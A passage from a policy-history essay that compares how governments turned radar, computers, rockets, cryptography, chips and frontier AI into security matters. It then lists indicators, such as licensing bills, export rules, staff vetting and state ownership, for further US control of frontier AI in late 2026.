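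*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of the *New York Times* story, adds that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency. OpenAI had reportedly told its researchers in mid-November to stop using its models on such problems. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request by 4 December, and it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. The two companies acknowledged in their joint statement, however, that they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when".

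Under the NSA's voluntary scheme of the early 1980s, academics sent in papers they had already written. Because the agency could not classify the companies' work, it had to rely on a request, and this time it asked them not to do the research at all.

The request was easier to make in 2026 because only a few companies had models this capable, and they already dealt with the NSA. But OpenAI and Anthropic had independently found weaknesses in encryption, much as British and American cryptographers independently developed public-key encryption in the 1970s. Other developers will probably find the weaknesses too once their models are good enough, and nobody has reported that the NSA made the same request to a Chinese laboratory. A pause can therefore give governments and companies more time to change their encryption, but it is unlikely to keep the mathematics secret permanently.

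## What the cases have in common, and what they do not

In two of the six cases, the US government was paying for the technology before anyone had shown that it worked. In two others, about two decades passed between a working device and the first dated legal control specific to it. The table compares the six technologies, using British dates for radar and American dates for the rest, except for the first working space launch, which was Soviet.

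| | Radar | Computers | Space launch | Cryptography | Semiconductors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | February 1935 | Late 1945 | October 1957 | November 1976 | 1958 | November 2022 |
| Security funding | By May 1935 | 1943 | 1946 | 1980 | By 1962 | By July 2025 |
| Legal control | 1935 | April 1964 | By 1954 | April 1978 | 1979 | October 2023 |
| Lag from demonstration to funding | Under 3 months | Funding 2 years earlier | Funding 11 years earlier | Almost 4 years | Up to 4 years | Up to 32 months |
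| Lag from demonstration to control | Months | 18 years | Control at least 3 years earlier | 17 months | 21 years | 11 months |
| Signal | Wilkins's calculation | Fear of Soviet bombers | Forecast of a light hydrogen bomb | Academic papers | Falling market share | Hacking ability of Mythos |
| Sponsor | Tizard Committee | George Valley | Trevor Gardner | NSA | Defense Science Board | White House officials, NSA |
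| Trigger | Daventry test | Soviet atomic test, 1949 | Von Neumann's report, 1954; Sputnik, 1957 | Public-key papers, 1976–77 | Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild, 1986 | Mythos, April 2026 |
| Rival | Germany | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | No single one | Soviet Union, Japan, China | China |
| Reversal | 1940, for the United States | Limits raised from 1994 | Satellites, by 1996 and in 2014 | January 2000 | 1990 and 2026 | January 2025 and June 2026 |

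These dates involve some judgment. A demonstration here means a device, test or publication that showed the capability was real. For computers this is ENIAC, because Britain kept the earlier Colossus secret. For cryptography it is Diffie and Hellman's paper, and for AI it is ChatGPT, which brought general-purpose models to officials' attention. Starting from AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 would lengthen the lag before the first control on AI from 11 months to more than seven years.

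Security funding means money for the technology itself, so ARPA's early grants for AI research do not count. The 1980 date for cryptography is when the NSA offered to pay for an academic's work. Legal control means the first dated order or law that bound people working on or selling the technology. General restrictions on trade with communist countries began before the dates given for computers and chips, so the lags for those two are upper limits. The signal, sponsor and trigger are those of the decision that most raised the technology's standing, which was not always the first legal control.

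The choice of country also affects the comparison. The US Navy observed the radar effect in June 1930 and made the project confidential within seven months, but Congress did not provide extra money until early 1935.

Despite these uncertainties, the cases show that officials could impose secrecy on their own projects almost at once, as they did with radar and missiles. Controls on private companies and researchers came slowly for computers and chips but quickly for cryptography and AI, where the government already had laws it could use. The 1978 secrecy order on cryptography was based on a 1951 act, and the 2023 AI reporting rule was based on a 1950 act.

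### Demonstrations and rivals

A convincing demonstration was neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to treat a technology as strategically vital. The Air Force backed the intercontinental missile in 1954 on a forecast of how light a bomb could become, three years before any such missile flew its full course. American naval engineers demonstrated radio detection in 1922 and 1930 but received little support. Demonstrations had the most effect when an official was already waiting for one. The Daventry test was no more advanced than the American demonstrations, but Dowding had asked for it and had money to spend if it worked.

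A foreign rival appears in every case except cryptography, where the NSA wanted to read many countries' messages. Rivalry helps explain why Britain moved faster on radar than the United States. But a rivalry that lasts for decades cannot explain why a decision came in one year rather than another. The Soviet Union was already the main adversary in 1948, when a Pentagon panel saw no use for a satellite that would justify its cost. China was the main rival throughout 2025, when the Trump administration was removing controls on AI, and in 2026, when the administration began to add them. The rival could also be an ally, as in the cases of France and Japan.

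### Public shocks

Public alarm played no part in the radar grant of 1935, the missile decision of 1954 or the chip controls of October 2022. It was important to the creation of NASA in 1958 and to the law that put satellites back on the munitions list in 1999. The difference seems to be who had to agree. A committee or a department can act on a secret briefing, but Congress usually needs a reason that voters and journalists can understand. One exception is the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress passed without any comparable scare.

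Most triggers led governments to take up work or ideas that already existed. Forrester was building Whirlwind before the Soviet atomic test, Aldridge had his case for expendable rockets ready before *Challenger*, and Bucy's categories were three years old when Congress adopted them. Sputnik also led to something new, because Eisenhower had a satellite programme but no plan for a civilian space agency. Mythos changed the direction of policy too. The White House had spent the previous year promoting AI and had to design its testing scheme after Mythos appeared. Even so, the voluntary testing agreements and the private export-control letter were existing tools.

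### Sponsors with a mission and a budget

Each major decision had an identifiable sponsor, and several long delays occurred when there was none. Nobody with authority pressed for American chip factories in the 1990s, although dependence on foreign ones was growing.

Germany is a harder test, because it had working radar, military funding and an obvious enemy. Ding and Dafoe blame rivalry between the armed services for its failure to exploit an early technical lead. The navy did not share its radar work with the air force, and nobody set up a channel between the radar units and the fighters. When British bombers attacked within days of the declaration of war, German radar detected them but no fighters took off. Germany had sponsors inside each service but none above them, whereas Tizard's committee advised on air defence as a whole.

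Anyone who looks back from a successful decision will find somebody who argued for it, so this explanation needs testing on a technology whose sponsor lost the argument.

### Dependency and the prospects for control

Dependency mattered for chips in 1987, rockets in 1986 and military AI in 2026, but it had little to do with the first decisions on radar, missiles or cryptography. Although it did not reliably lead governments to act, where it mattered it shaped their remedies, which were subsidies, second suppliers and contract terms.

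The two kinds of measure can also conflict. Ding and Dafoe give the example of chip-making equipment, a market in which American firms had about half of world sales. Restricting exports exploits China's dependence on those firms, but it also shifts sales to European and Japanese competitors, who can spend the revenue on improving their own machines. The Dutch and Japanese export controls of 2023 reduced this problem but did not remove it.

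Officials imposed controls before they knew whether a technology could be controlled. They tried to restrict cryptography after its main ideas were in print, and they kept limiting single computers when buyers could link several together. Whether a technology could be controlled had more influence on how long a measure lasted than on whether governments adopted it. Controls on chip-making equipment had a better chance of success because few companies could supply it. Even then, the timing of a reversal usually depended on who was losing money. Encryption controls stayed in place for several years after their technical justification had gone, and ended when the internet gave companies a large market to lose.

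### How the four theories fare

Kingdon's account fits the timing best. It predicts that a prepared proposal will matter more than the size of the alarm, as it did for most of the triggers. It also explains opportunities that passed without new policy, as when Senator Gregg tried to restrict encryption after September 2001 but had no organised support. It fits Mythos least well, because the alarm came before the policy.

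Securitization theory fits the small, secret decisions well, and von Neumann's statement of "grave concern" is close to a textbook example. The theory explains much less about an official raising a computer's speed limit, and it only partly fits the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models.

Leung's model describes a later stage in which firms lead and the state tries to stop them from spreading what they make. It does not predict the year that stage will begin, or explain why the US government loosened its AI policy in 2025 and tightened it in 2026.

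The strategic formula is better at explaining why chips and rockets deserved attention than when they got it. Ding and Dafoe find the same gap in their case study of American rivalry with Japan. A national panel set up in 1990 to identify critical technologies gave no criteria for "critical" and left the choice to 13 people from government and industry. The formula was meant to improve such choices, so choices that don't follow it do not refute it.

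### The problem of choosing winners

The table includes radar, computers, rockets, cryptography and chips because they became important and governments treated them as such. This makes it harder to establish any of the causes discussed so far. For example, even if nearly all the technologies that gained security treatment had a foreign rival, rivalry would explain very little if most of the technologies that never gained it had one too.

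Leung's study has a similar limitation. She considered only technologies that had passed from research through commercial growth to maturity. This made sense for building a life-cycle model, but it excluded technologies that disappointed after officials had promoted them.

Failed attempts within the successful cases, such as the Navy's neglect of radar in 1922, help a little in testing the supposed causes. Three other technologies provide a better test, because several of those causes were present in each but the result was different.

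### High-definition television

High-definition television roughly doubles the number of lines in a picture and of points in each line. With a wider screen and better sound, it needs at least five times as much information as the older system, according to Physics Today's *Future of Electronics Companies at Stake in Development of New TV Systems* (1991). Japan's public broadcaster began work on it in 1964, and by 1984 Japanese companies were selling studio equipment. European governments and firms started a joint project in 1986, with about 1,700 engineers and technicians. Zenith, the only significant U.S.-owned television maker left, had 14 percent of the American market.

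The argument for treating HDTV as strategic closely resembled the one for chips. *The Big Picture* (1990), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, set out the case that HDTV was advancing displays, data storage and signal-processing chips that computers and weapons would also need. If foreign companies controlled those parts, they might withhold them. Fujitsu had reportedly kept the American supercomputer company Cray waiting many months for critical chips. The study also included the sceptics' reply that companies would invest without help if the market was so promising.

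In November 1988 executives from AT&T, IBM, Apple and other companies met to plan a joint effort, and the Los Angeles Times' *Industry Asks U.S. for Help in Developing New TV Sets* named Sematech as a possible model. The next month the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, announced a three-year, $30 million programme for high-resolution displays. DARPA received 87 proposals requesting about $200 million. In May 1989 an industry task force asked the government for $1.35 billion over six years, 45 times what DARPA had offered.

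The Bush administration considered and rejected an industrial policy for HDTV. Physics Today reported that officials who disagreed were told to fall in line or leave. In April 1990 the Pentagon removed Craig Fields, DARPA's director and the most prominent supporter of HDTV, after he invested $4 million of the agency's money in a small chip company in return for a share of its profits. Eleven members of Congress demanded his reinstatement the next day, without success.

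HDTV had working equipment, a powerful foreign competitor, a sponsor with a budget, and the argument that the United States would otherwise depend on foreign suppliers. That was not enough without the consent of the White House, where the chief of staff, the budget director and the chief economic adviser all opposed industrial policy. Fields's agency, DARPA, also had no legal authority to promote a civilian industry directly, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out.

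White House opposition alone cannot explain why HDTV fared worse than Sematech. Time's *High Tech's Fickle Helping Hand* reported that the administration wanted to end federal support for both, yet Sematech kept its money. Sematech's members already made or used chips and had agreed on a plan. The television coalition had almost no manufacturers, and it began to split in November 1989, when the American chip makers' association reached a preliminary agreement to supply Japanese HDTV producers.

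The Pentagon kept funding display research even though the White House had rejected a national programme to rebuild an industry, so "dropped" is also too strong a word. According to DARPA's *High Definition Systems*, the agency renamed its display programme in 1990 and continued it until 1993. Hart (1994), in *Policies Toward Advanced Display in the Clinton Administration*, calls the new name cosmetic and adds that funding rose, thanks to supporters in Congress. By February 1993 the agency had spent at least $70 million on 85 projects.

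American firms developed the digital systems that overtook the Japanese and European ones. *Technology*, published in the free-market magazine Reason, argued that they pulled ahead because Washington left them to compete, but a federal regulator had organised the tests and set the conditions. Whether the White House was right does not help explain its decision, because officials had to decide before they knew how the technology would turn out.

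### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Three months after losing his post, Fields became president of a research consortium in Texas that American companies had formed in the early 1980s, during an earlier scare about Japan. Its first president was Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA.

The Fifth Generation project caused that scare. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented it at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and launched it the next year. The ten-year project was supposed to produce computers that could draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, using many processors at once. American researchers warned that Japan might take over the computer industry.

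DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. The programme combined research on chips and parallel computers with three military goals: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) portray DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, as the programme's salesman. They found that even people who had worked on it disagreed about its goals and achievements.

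Neither project delivered machine intelligence. The Japanese built working parallel machines, but few customers wanted them because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners, which suggests it no longer considered the technology vital. The American programme produced useful hardware and software, then gradually became part of a broader effort on supercomputers.

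In the 1980s, a rival, a sponsor and a large budget were enough to win security funding for AI, but they did not lead to significant legal controls on AI software, which had little worth protecting. The comparison with the 2020s is unusually close, because the country, the technology and several of the agencies are the same. The main differences are that the later models worked and that private companies could sell them to anyone.

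Officials will fund a technology, and keep their own work on it secret, on the basis of a forecast. But in the cases here, they restricted private companies and researchers only after someone had demonstrated the capability.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California joined pieces of DNA from different sources and put them into bacteria, which copied them. The method, known as recombinant DNA, made it possible to move genes between species. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg publicly asked other researchers to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide how the work could safely resume.

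They proposed matching the precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and scientists would not attempt the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. These bound researchers who received federal money but not private companies. Congress debated extending them to everyone but passed no law. From 1979 the NIH relaxed its rules as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

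By most of the tests in this comparison, recombinant DNA should have interested security agencies. The technique clearly worked, and its inventors had publicly warned that it could be dangerous. Control was practical because the few laboratories that used it depended on government grants. Leung gives biotechnology the highest rating for economic value, security relevance and breadth of use. Ding and Dafoe count recombinant DNA as strategic from 1980.

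Recombinant DNA research lacked a security sponsor and a visible foreign rival. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, so no US military service was looking for new weapons of this kind. The organisers at Asilomar left biological warfare off the agenda. An international ban on biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly expanded its own programme, which used genetic engineering. The US government did not learn the scale of this until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989, so the Soviet programme did not affect its earlier decisions about the technology.

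The problem went to the NIH because the NIH was already paying for the work. It treated the risk as one of laboratory accidents and wrote rules about equipment and procedures. If the Army had been the main funder, officials might well have treated the same experiments as a matter of secrecy.

Official lists did not change this. Ding and Dafoe report that four influential studies in the late 1980s and early 1990s named biotechnology a critical technology, but none examined whether it needed more federal money. A separate study suggested that, because private companies were doing so well, Congress consider cutting support for basic biomedical research and spending the money on applications in farming, chemicals and waste treatment.

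Security controls came later. In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. In 2002, 27 years after Asilomar, Congress required laboratories that held certain dangerous pathogens to register. The anthrax was not genetically engineered, and the law covered dangerous organisms rather than the technique, so the government never treated recombinant DNA itself the way it treated cryptography.

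This case shows that a powerful technology that works and can be controlled does not necessarily become a security matter, even when its inventors warn the public about it. Together with the other two comparisons, it suggests that binding security controls on private work require a capability that works, a foreign danger that officials can see, a security agency whose mission covers the problem, and the consent of whoever can block the decision. Cryptography fits this pattern least well because it had no single foreign rival, although the NSA's whole mission concerned foreign governments.

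### Can so few cases support a general claim?

Six causes that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, and nine technologies can cover at most nine of them. That is too few to separate the effects of rivals from those of sponsors statistically.

The cases are also connected. The 1964 memorandum on France restricted both computers and help with missiles. The US government created ARPA because of Sputnik, and the agency later paid for AI and display research. Officials who restricted chip exports in 2022 could learn from the history of computer controls. If one case influenced the next, a resemblance between them may show only that the government repeated what it had done before.

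Most of the evidence is American, and some of the patterns probably do not apply elsewhere. American companies losing sales could appeal to Congress, sue the government or lobby a president, and this pressure led to several reversals. China's 863 Programme had a visible rival and expert sponsors, as the American cases did, but it needed only Deng's approval, with no support from industry and no public alarm. British radar and the French rocket programme suggest that rivals and dependency matter in other democracies too, though two or three examples are too few to show how much.

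A small number of cases can still disprove a general rule, because one clear exception is enough. The missile decision of 1954 shows that neither public alarm nor a working demonstration is always necessary. HDTV shows that a sponsor with money can lose. The four conditions that the comparison cases suggest have no such support. They are the explanation that remains after these exceptions, and another case could undermine them too.

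Secrecy also biases the selection of cases, and adding more cases would not fix this. Historians can study GCHQ's decision to hide public-key encryption only because outsiders made the same discovery and the agency eventually wanted the credit. If a government has suppressed a technology that nobody else rediscovered, that technology will be missing from any list of cases.

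## Indicators of further government control of frontier AI

By December 2026, frontier AI met all four conditions that the comparison cases suggest for binding security controls. Models could find and exploit serious software flaws, officials saw China as a danger, the NSA's mission covered the problem, and the White House had become willing to intervene. These conditions make further controls plausible but do not show which would come next. The preparations each measure requires are a better guide, and outsiders can observe some of them.

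| Possible step | Indicators | Earlier case | Likely warning | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing law | Power to block models enters the annual defence bill; Congress funds a regulator; the White House backs a text | Satellite law, 1998 | Six months to three years | Bills and drafts only |
| Standing export rule for models | Commerce withdraws its old advice on cloud access; the Senate passes the remote-access bill; Commerce lists a class of models | Chip rule, 2022 | Days to two months | None in force |
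| Secrecy over research | Laboratories stop publishing on a subject; contracts require review before publication | Radar, 1936; cryptography, 1980 | Often none | Reported request to pause work on breaking encryption |
| Clearances or nationality limits | Government vets laboratory staff; contracts require cleared staff; job advertisements require citizenship | Anthropic letter, June 2026 | Days for an order, months for clearances | No general rule |
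| Compulsory production orders | Priority ratings on computing contracts; agreements on emergency access to data centres | Korean War, 1950 | Days | Threatened in February, not used |
| State ownership | A signed letter of intent; a named fund to hold the shares | Intel, 2025 | Weeks | Under discussion |
| Reversal | Officials stop enforcing a rule; an uncontrolled model matches the controlled one; the company makes promises | Encryption, 2000; model weights, 2025 | Days to several years | June controls lifted after 18 days |

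The warning times are rough estimates because each is based on only a few cases. They are shortest where one official can act alone and longest where Congress has to vote.

### Strong and weak indicators

Government actions are strong indicators of further control when they commit officials to something. Funding one programme usually means taking money from another, a classified test needs cleared staff, and lawyers who draft a rule must decide whom it will bind. Speeches are weaker indicators because they don't commit anyone. The talk of a "Sputnik moment" in January 2025, for example, led to no controls on American models.

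Even a strong indicator is evidence only for particular measures. DARPA's billion-dollar Strategic Computing programme led to no significant controls on AI software, so a budget line for AI suggests more funding rather than restrictions. Testing is also an ambiguous sign of control. *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026 and that every major American laboratory was taking part. But the centre had kept its testing agreements throughout 2025, when policy was moving away from government control. The order of 2 June 2026 was a stronger sign because it let the NSA decide which models to examine.

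Draft rules and orders are better evidence that officials will act than of what they will do. By March 2026 Commerce Department officials had drafted regulations that would require American approval for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The department soon withdrew its proposal, which would have made foreign operators of very large computing clusters invest in American infrastructure, according to 3DTested's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, citing Reuters. Eight months later it issued a narrower rule on overseas data centres. Similarly, President Trump cancelled the executive order on testing in May and signed a weaker version in June.

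### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method and are not an estimate for any measure in the table. Suppose that the chance of a given control within two years is 20 percent before anyone looks at the indicators. Suppose also that a certain indicator appeared in four of five past cases where governments adopted the control, and in two of five comparison cases where they did not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the indicator raises the probability to

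(0.2 × 4/5) / (0.2 × 4/5 + 0.8 × 2/5) = 0.16/0.48 ≈ 33%.

With only ten cases, one more could change the fractions noticeably. A common correction adds one case with the indicator and one without it to each group. The fractions then become 5/7 and 3/7, and the probability falls to about 29 percent. Other counts give quite different results with the same correction.

| Seen before the control | Seen in comparison cases | New probability |
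|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 23% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 29% |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 56% |

Talk of a foreign rival comes before nearly every government control on a technology, but it was just as prominent in debates over high-definition television and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, where no controls followed. It is therefore a weak indicator, since an indicator is informative mainly if it is rare when controls don't follow.

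The result also depends on the starting probability. If that were 5 percent, the indicator in the middle row would raise it only to 8 percent. Two such indicators would raise the original 20 percent to 41 percent if they were independent, but indicators seldom are. A budget request and a draft rule may both follow from one official's decision, and counting them separately would then overstate the evidence.

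### A licensing law

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. This is licensing in the full sense.
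- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would have independent organisations check the companies. In Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which describes the July version, a new under secretary licenses these organisations, not the models.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let officials limit how fast models improve, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

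An earlier bill, from July, would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That draft would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, and California, New York and Illinois already have laws on safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

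The number of bills is a weak indicator. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The annual defence bill deserves more attention because Congress almost always passes it. Congress used it in 1998 to return satellites to the munitions list, and in 2018 to rewrite export law and bar Huawei equipment from federal agencies. The satellite provision became law six months after the first newspaper story. Without such a scare, Congress can take much longer. It took three years to adopt Bucy's ideas on manufacturing know-how, and 19 months to fund the chip subsidies it had already authorised.

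Satellite makers and software companies fought the controls on their products, but some AI companies are asking for legislation. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to Rep. Whitesides's office, which was promoting a bill to monitor AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic has circulated its own draft law. Ackerman (2026) complains in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the draft would let regulators block a model only if the likely harm exceeded 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies that help write a law are less likely to fight it, but they may also get to set thresholds that suit them.

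The voluntary scheme may become stricter without a new law. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care once most of an industry has joined, so a company that stays out risks its reputation. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand unreleased models to an American intelligence agency.

Published criteria would be one indicator of a more formal system. At present the NSA director helps set the secret threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. It also recommends that the government publish the qualifications for the "trusted partners" who get models early. Either change would give companies something definite to appeal against, as a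 licensing law would.

The September accord will be tested sooner. The companies must hire auditors by 31 December, and the task force's 120-day period, which began in mid-October according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), ends in mid-February 2027. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps to lead the task force. His commission can sue companies for deceiving the public, so a company that broke a published promise might face a lawsuit even though the accord has no legal force. If a company missed a deadline without consequences, that would be evidence that the accord is voluntary in practice.

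### A standing export rule for models

The June letter applied to two models from one company. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could next use category 0Y521, a temporary place on the dual-use list for items that officials want to control before writing a permanent entry. Such a listing would show every developer which technical features concern the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security has listed models before, in entry 4E091, its unenforced control on model weights.

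A less obvious indicator is whether the department's old advisory opinions on remote use of software stay on its website. A general rule on access to models would contradict those opinions, so officials would probably withdraw or replace them at about the same time. Senate approval of the remote-access bill that the House passed in January would be a stronger sign, because it would settle the department's authority.

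The department sent private letters about chips before it published a general rule. It wrote to Nvidia in late August 2022, and the rule followed about six weeks later. By December 2026, no general rule on models had followed the June letter, perhaps because Anthropic's promises gave officials much of what they wanted.

Outsiders may get very little warning of another letter. The department sent the June letter three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Without an interagency review, a decision moves faster and fewer people have a chance to leak it.

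### Secrecy and limits on staff

A sudden stop in publication on one subject, like the one that revealed the US Navy's radar in 1936, is still a useful indicator of government control. It is weaker evidence now because AI companies also withhold research for commercial reasons. The evidence would be stronger if several competitors stopped publishing on the same subject within a few weeks.

The government would need to fund a company's research or take part in it before it could classify the work. Contracts that let officials review results before publication, as Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant did, would therefore be a strong indicator of further control. Requests are even harder to detect than contracts. The public did not learn of the NSA's request on encryption until weeks after OpenAI had reportedly begun to restrict such work.

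Limits on staff would be easier to see because they would affect so many people. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It cites a report in The Information that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June order, but ten days later the letter to Anthropic had the effect of such a ban at that company until officials relaxed it.

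Just Security favours vetting employees according to what they can access, as defence contractors already do. Most staff would need only a basic check. People who test models for weapons knowledge would need a closer one, and the few who can move model weights would face the strictest. Trump's memorandum of 5 June lists help with vetting among the ways security agencies may work with AI companies. If the agencies provide that help, limits based on role become more likely than a ban based on nationality.

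Chinese nationals would still face restrictions, because some licence exceptions cover citizens of partner countries but not of China, and the munitions rules set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. If a model's answers could count as weapons data, a company might have to keep Chinese nationals on its staff out of certain tests.

A requirement for formal security clearances would give the longest warning. Many clearances are open only to US citizens, so companies would have to change their recruitment or move foreign staff to other work before the requirement took effect.

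### Production orders

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the company had three days to respond. A company facing a similar threat in the future might have no more time than that.

The government is more likely to issue priority orders for data centre capacity than for AI models. Computing power is scarce, and the owner of a data centre can move one customer ahead of another. A model can serve many customers at once, so the armed forces are less likely to have to wait for it. Hegseth wanted Claude on different terms, and it is uncertain whether the Defense Production Act lets the government demand a version of a product that its maker does not sell. The clearest sign that the government is preparing to order data centre capacity would be the Pentagon signing one of the emergency-access agreements that the 2025 AI Action Plan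 called for.

### The debate over state ownership

Supporters of public ownership want different things from it. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. In the summer of 2026, President Trump said he wanted "almost a partnership with the American public" and spoke of companies giving something back. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly suggested that each leading company give 5 percent of its shares to American sovereign funds, which invest on the state's behalf (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent would be worth about $42.6 billion, nearly five times what the government paid for its stake in Intel.

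Ackerman argues for outright seizure, using the Defense Production Act. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and sees control of it as a contest over sovereignty that the people must win. He would not pay the owners, who he says "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted and supported a government role in frontier AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought start-ups could not protect such a powerful technology from foreign spies and should not be left to control it. He imagined an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with large defence contractors than to literal nationalisation.

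Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a small government stake in AI companies has the same fault as a full takeover, because both assume that AI is "too important to be left to competitive markets". He sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, and thinks a government that owned part of the industry would end up choosing which companies and technical methods to support. He would rather deal with AI's effects through broad taxes or general regulations.

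Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), reads OpenAI's offer as a payment to avoid political attacks and asks who would bear the loss if inflated share prices fell. He also points out that technology investors who had denounced President Biden's mild rules as a threat to the industry were not objecting to Trump's much larger demands.

Ackerman's nationalisation proposal has the most serious legal problem. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Defense Production Act powers that officials have discussed concern orders and information, not ownership. When President Harry Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. Ackerman worries that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, but nationalisation would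 put their models under its direct control.

Thierer's warning fits the Plan Calcul, which did not give France an independent computer company. The warning applies less well to a passive 5 percent holding, which would spread some of the profits without giving the government much control. But the holding would also give officials a financial interest in their decisions about the company's models.

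Opinion in Washington about government investment in companies has already changed a great deal. In 1990 Craig Fields lost his post at DARPA over its small investment in a chip company. In August 2025 President Trump announced a government stake in Intel about two weeks after demanding that its chief executive resign. The next stake could come as quickly, although a signed letter of intent would be much better evidence of one than reports of talks.

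### Reversal

Encryption controls lasted for years after foreign alternatives had become common, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, partly because officials had imposed them by private letter. Lutnick could lift them with another letter, and he had something to gain from doing so. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and mentioned the company's promises to cooperate. Such promises are a good sign that a control on one company is about to end.

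The best early sign that a general rule will be repealed is an announcement that officials will not enforce it. For the AI diffusion rule, that announcement came 18 months before the repeal. Repealing a rule does not necessarily end the policy behind it. The Commerce Department had promised "a much simpler rule", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, but the chip rule that accompanied the repeal ran to 132 pages.

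Competition could also force a reversal. If a Chinese company released a downloadable model as good at hacking as a covered American one, delaying the American model would reduce its sales without keeping the capability from anyone. American companies could then make the same argument that software makers made against encryption export controls in the 1990s.

### Why frontier AI may not follow the earlier cases

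Private investors pay for most frontier AI, whereas the US government paid for most early computing. Officials therefore cannot do much to slow or steer the field by cutting budgets or placing orders. They have to use law, threats or persuasion, and the companies can afford to fight the government in court.

Frontier models have customers all over the world from the day they are released. The June letter immediately cut off people in dozens of countries, whereas a secret decision about radar in 1936 affected no customers. It is almost impossible to control a released model quietly, so officials have a reason to intervene before release, when fewer people will notice.

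R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. A 30-day review of each model would take up about 60 percent of that gap, though engineers can work on the next model in the meantime. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, and a laboratory releasing at this pace would put out about eleven more models in that time. Competitors can match a model or copy much of its ability through distillation within months, so a control that takes a year to write may protect a capability that is already widely available.

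Government agencies need the AI companies' help to judge what they are controlling. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that even the government's faster routes for hiring outside experts routinely take three to six months. Security clearance rules also exclude many of the foreign researchers the field relies on. The NSA was in a stronger position in the 1970s, when it knew more about cryptography than the academics it was trying to restrain.

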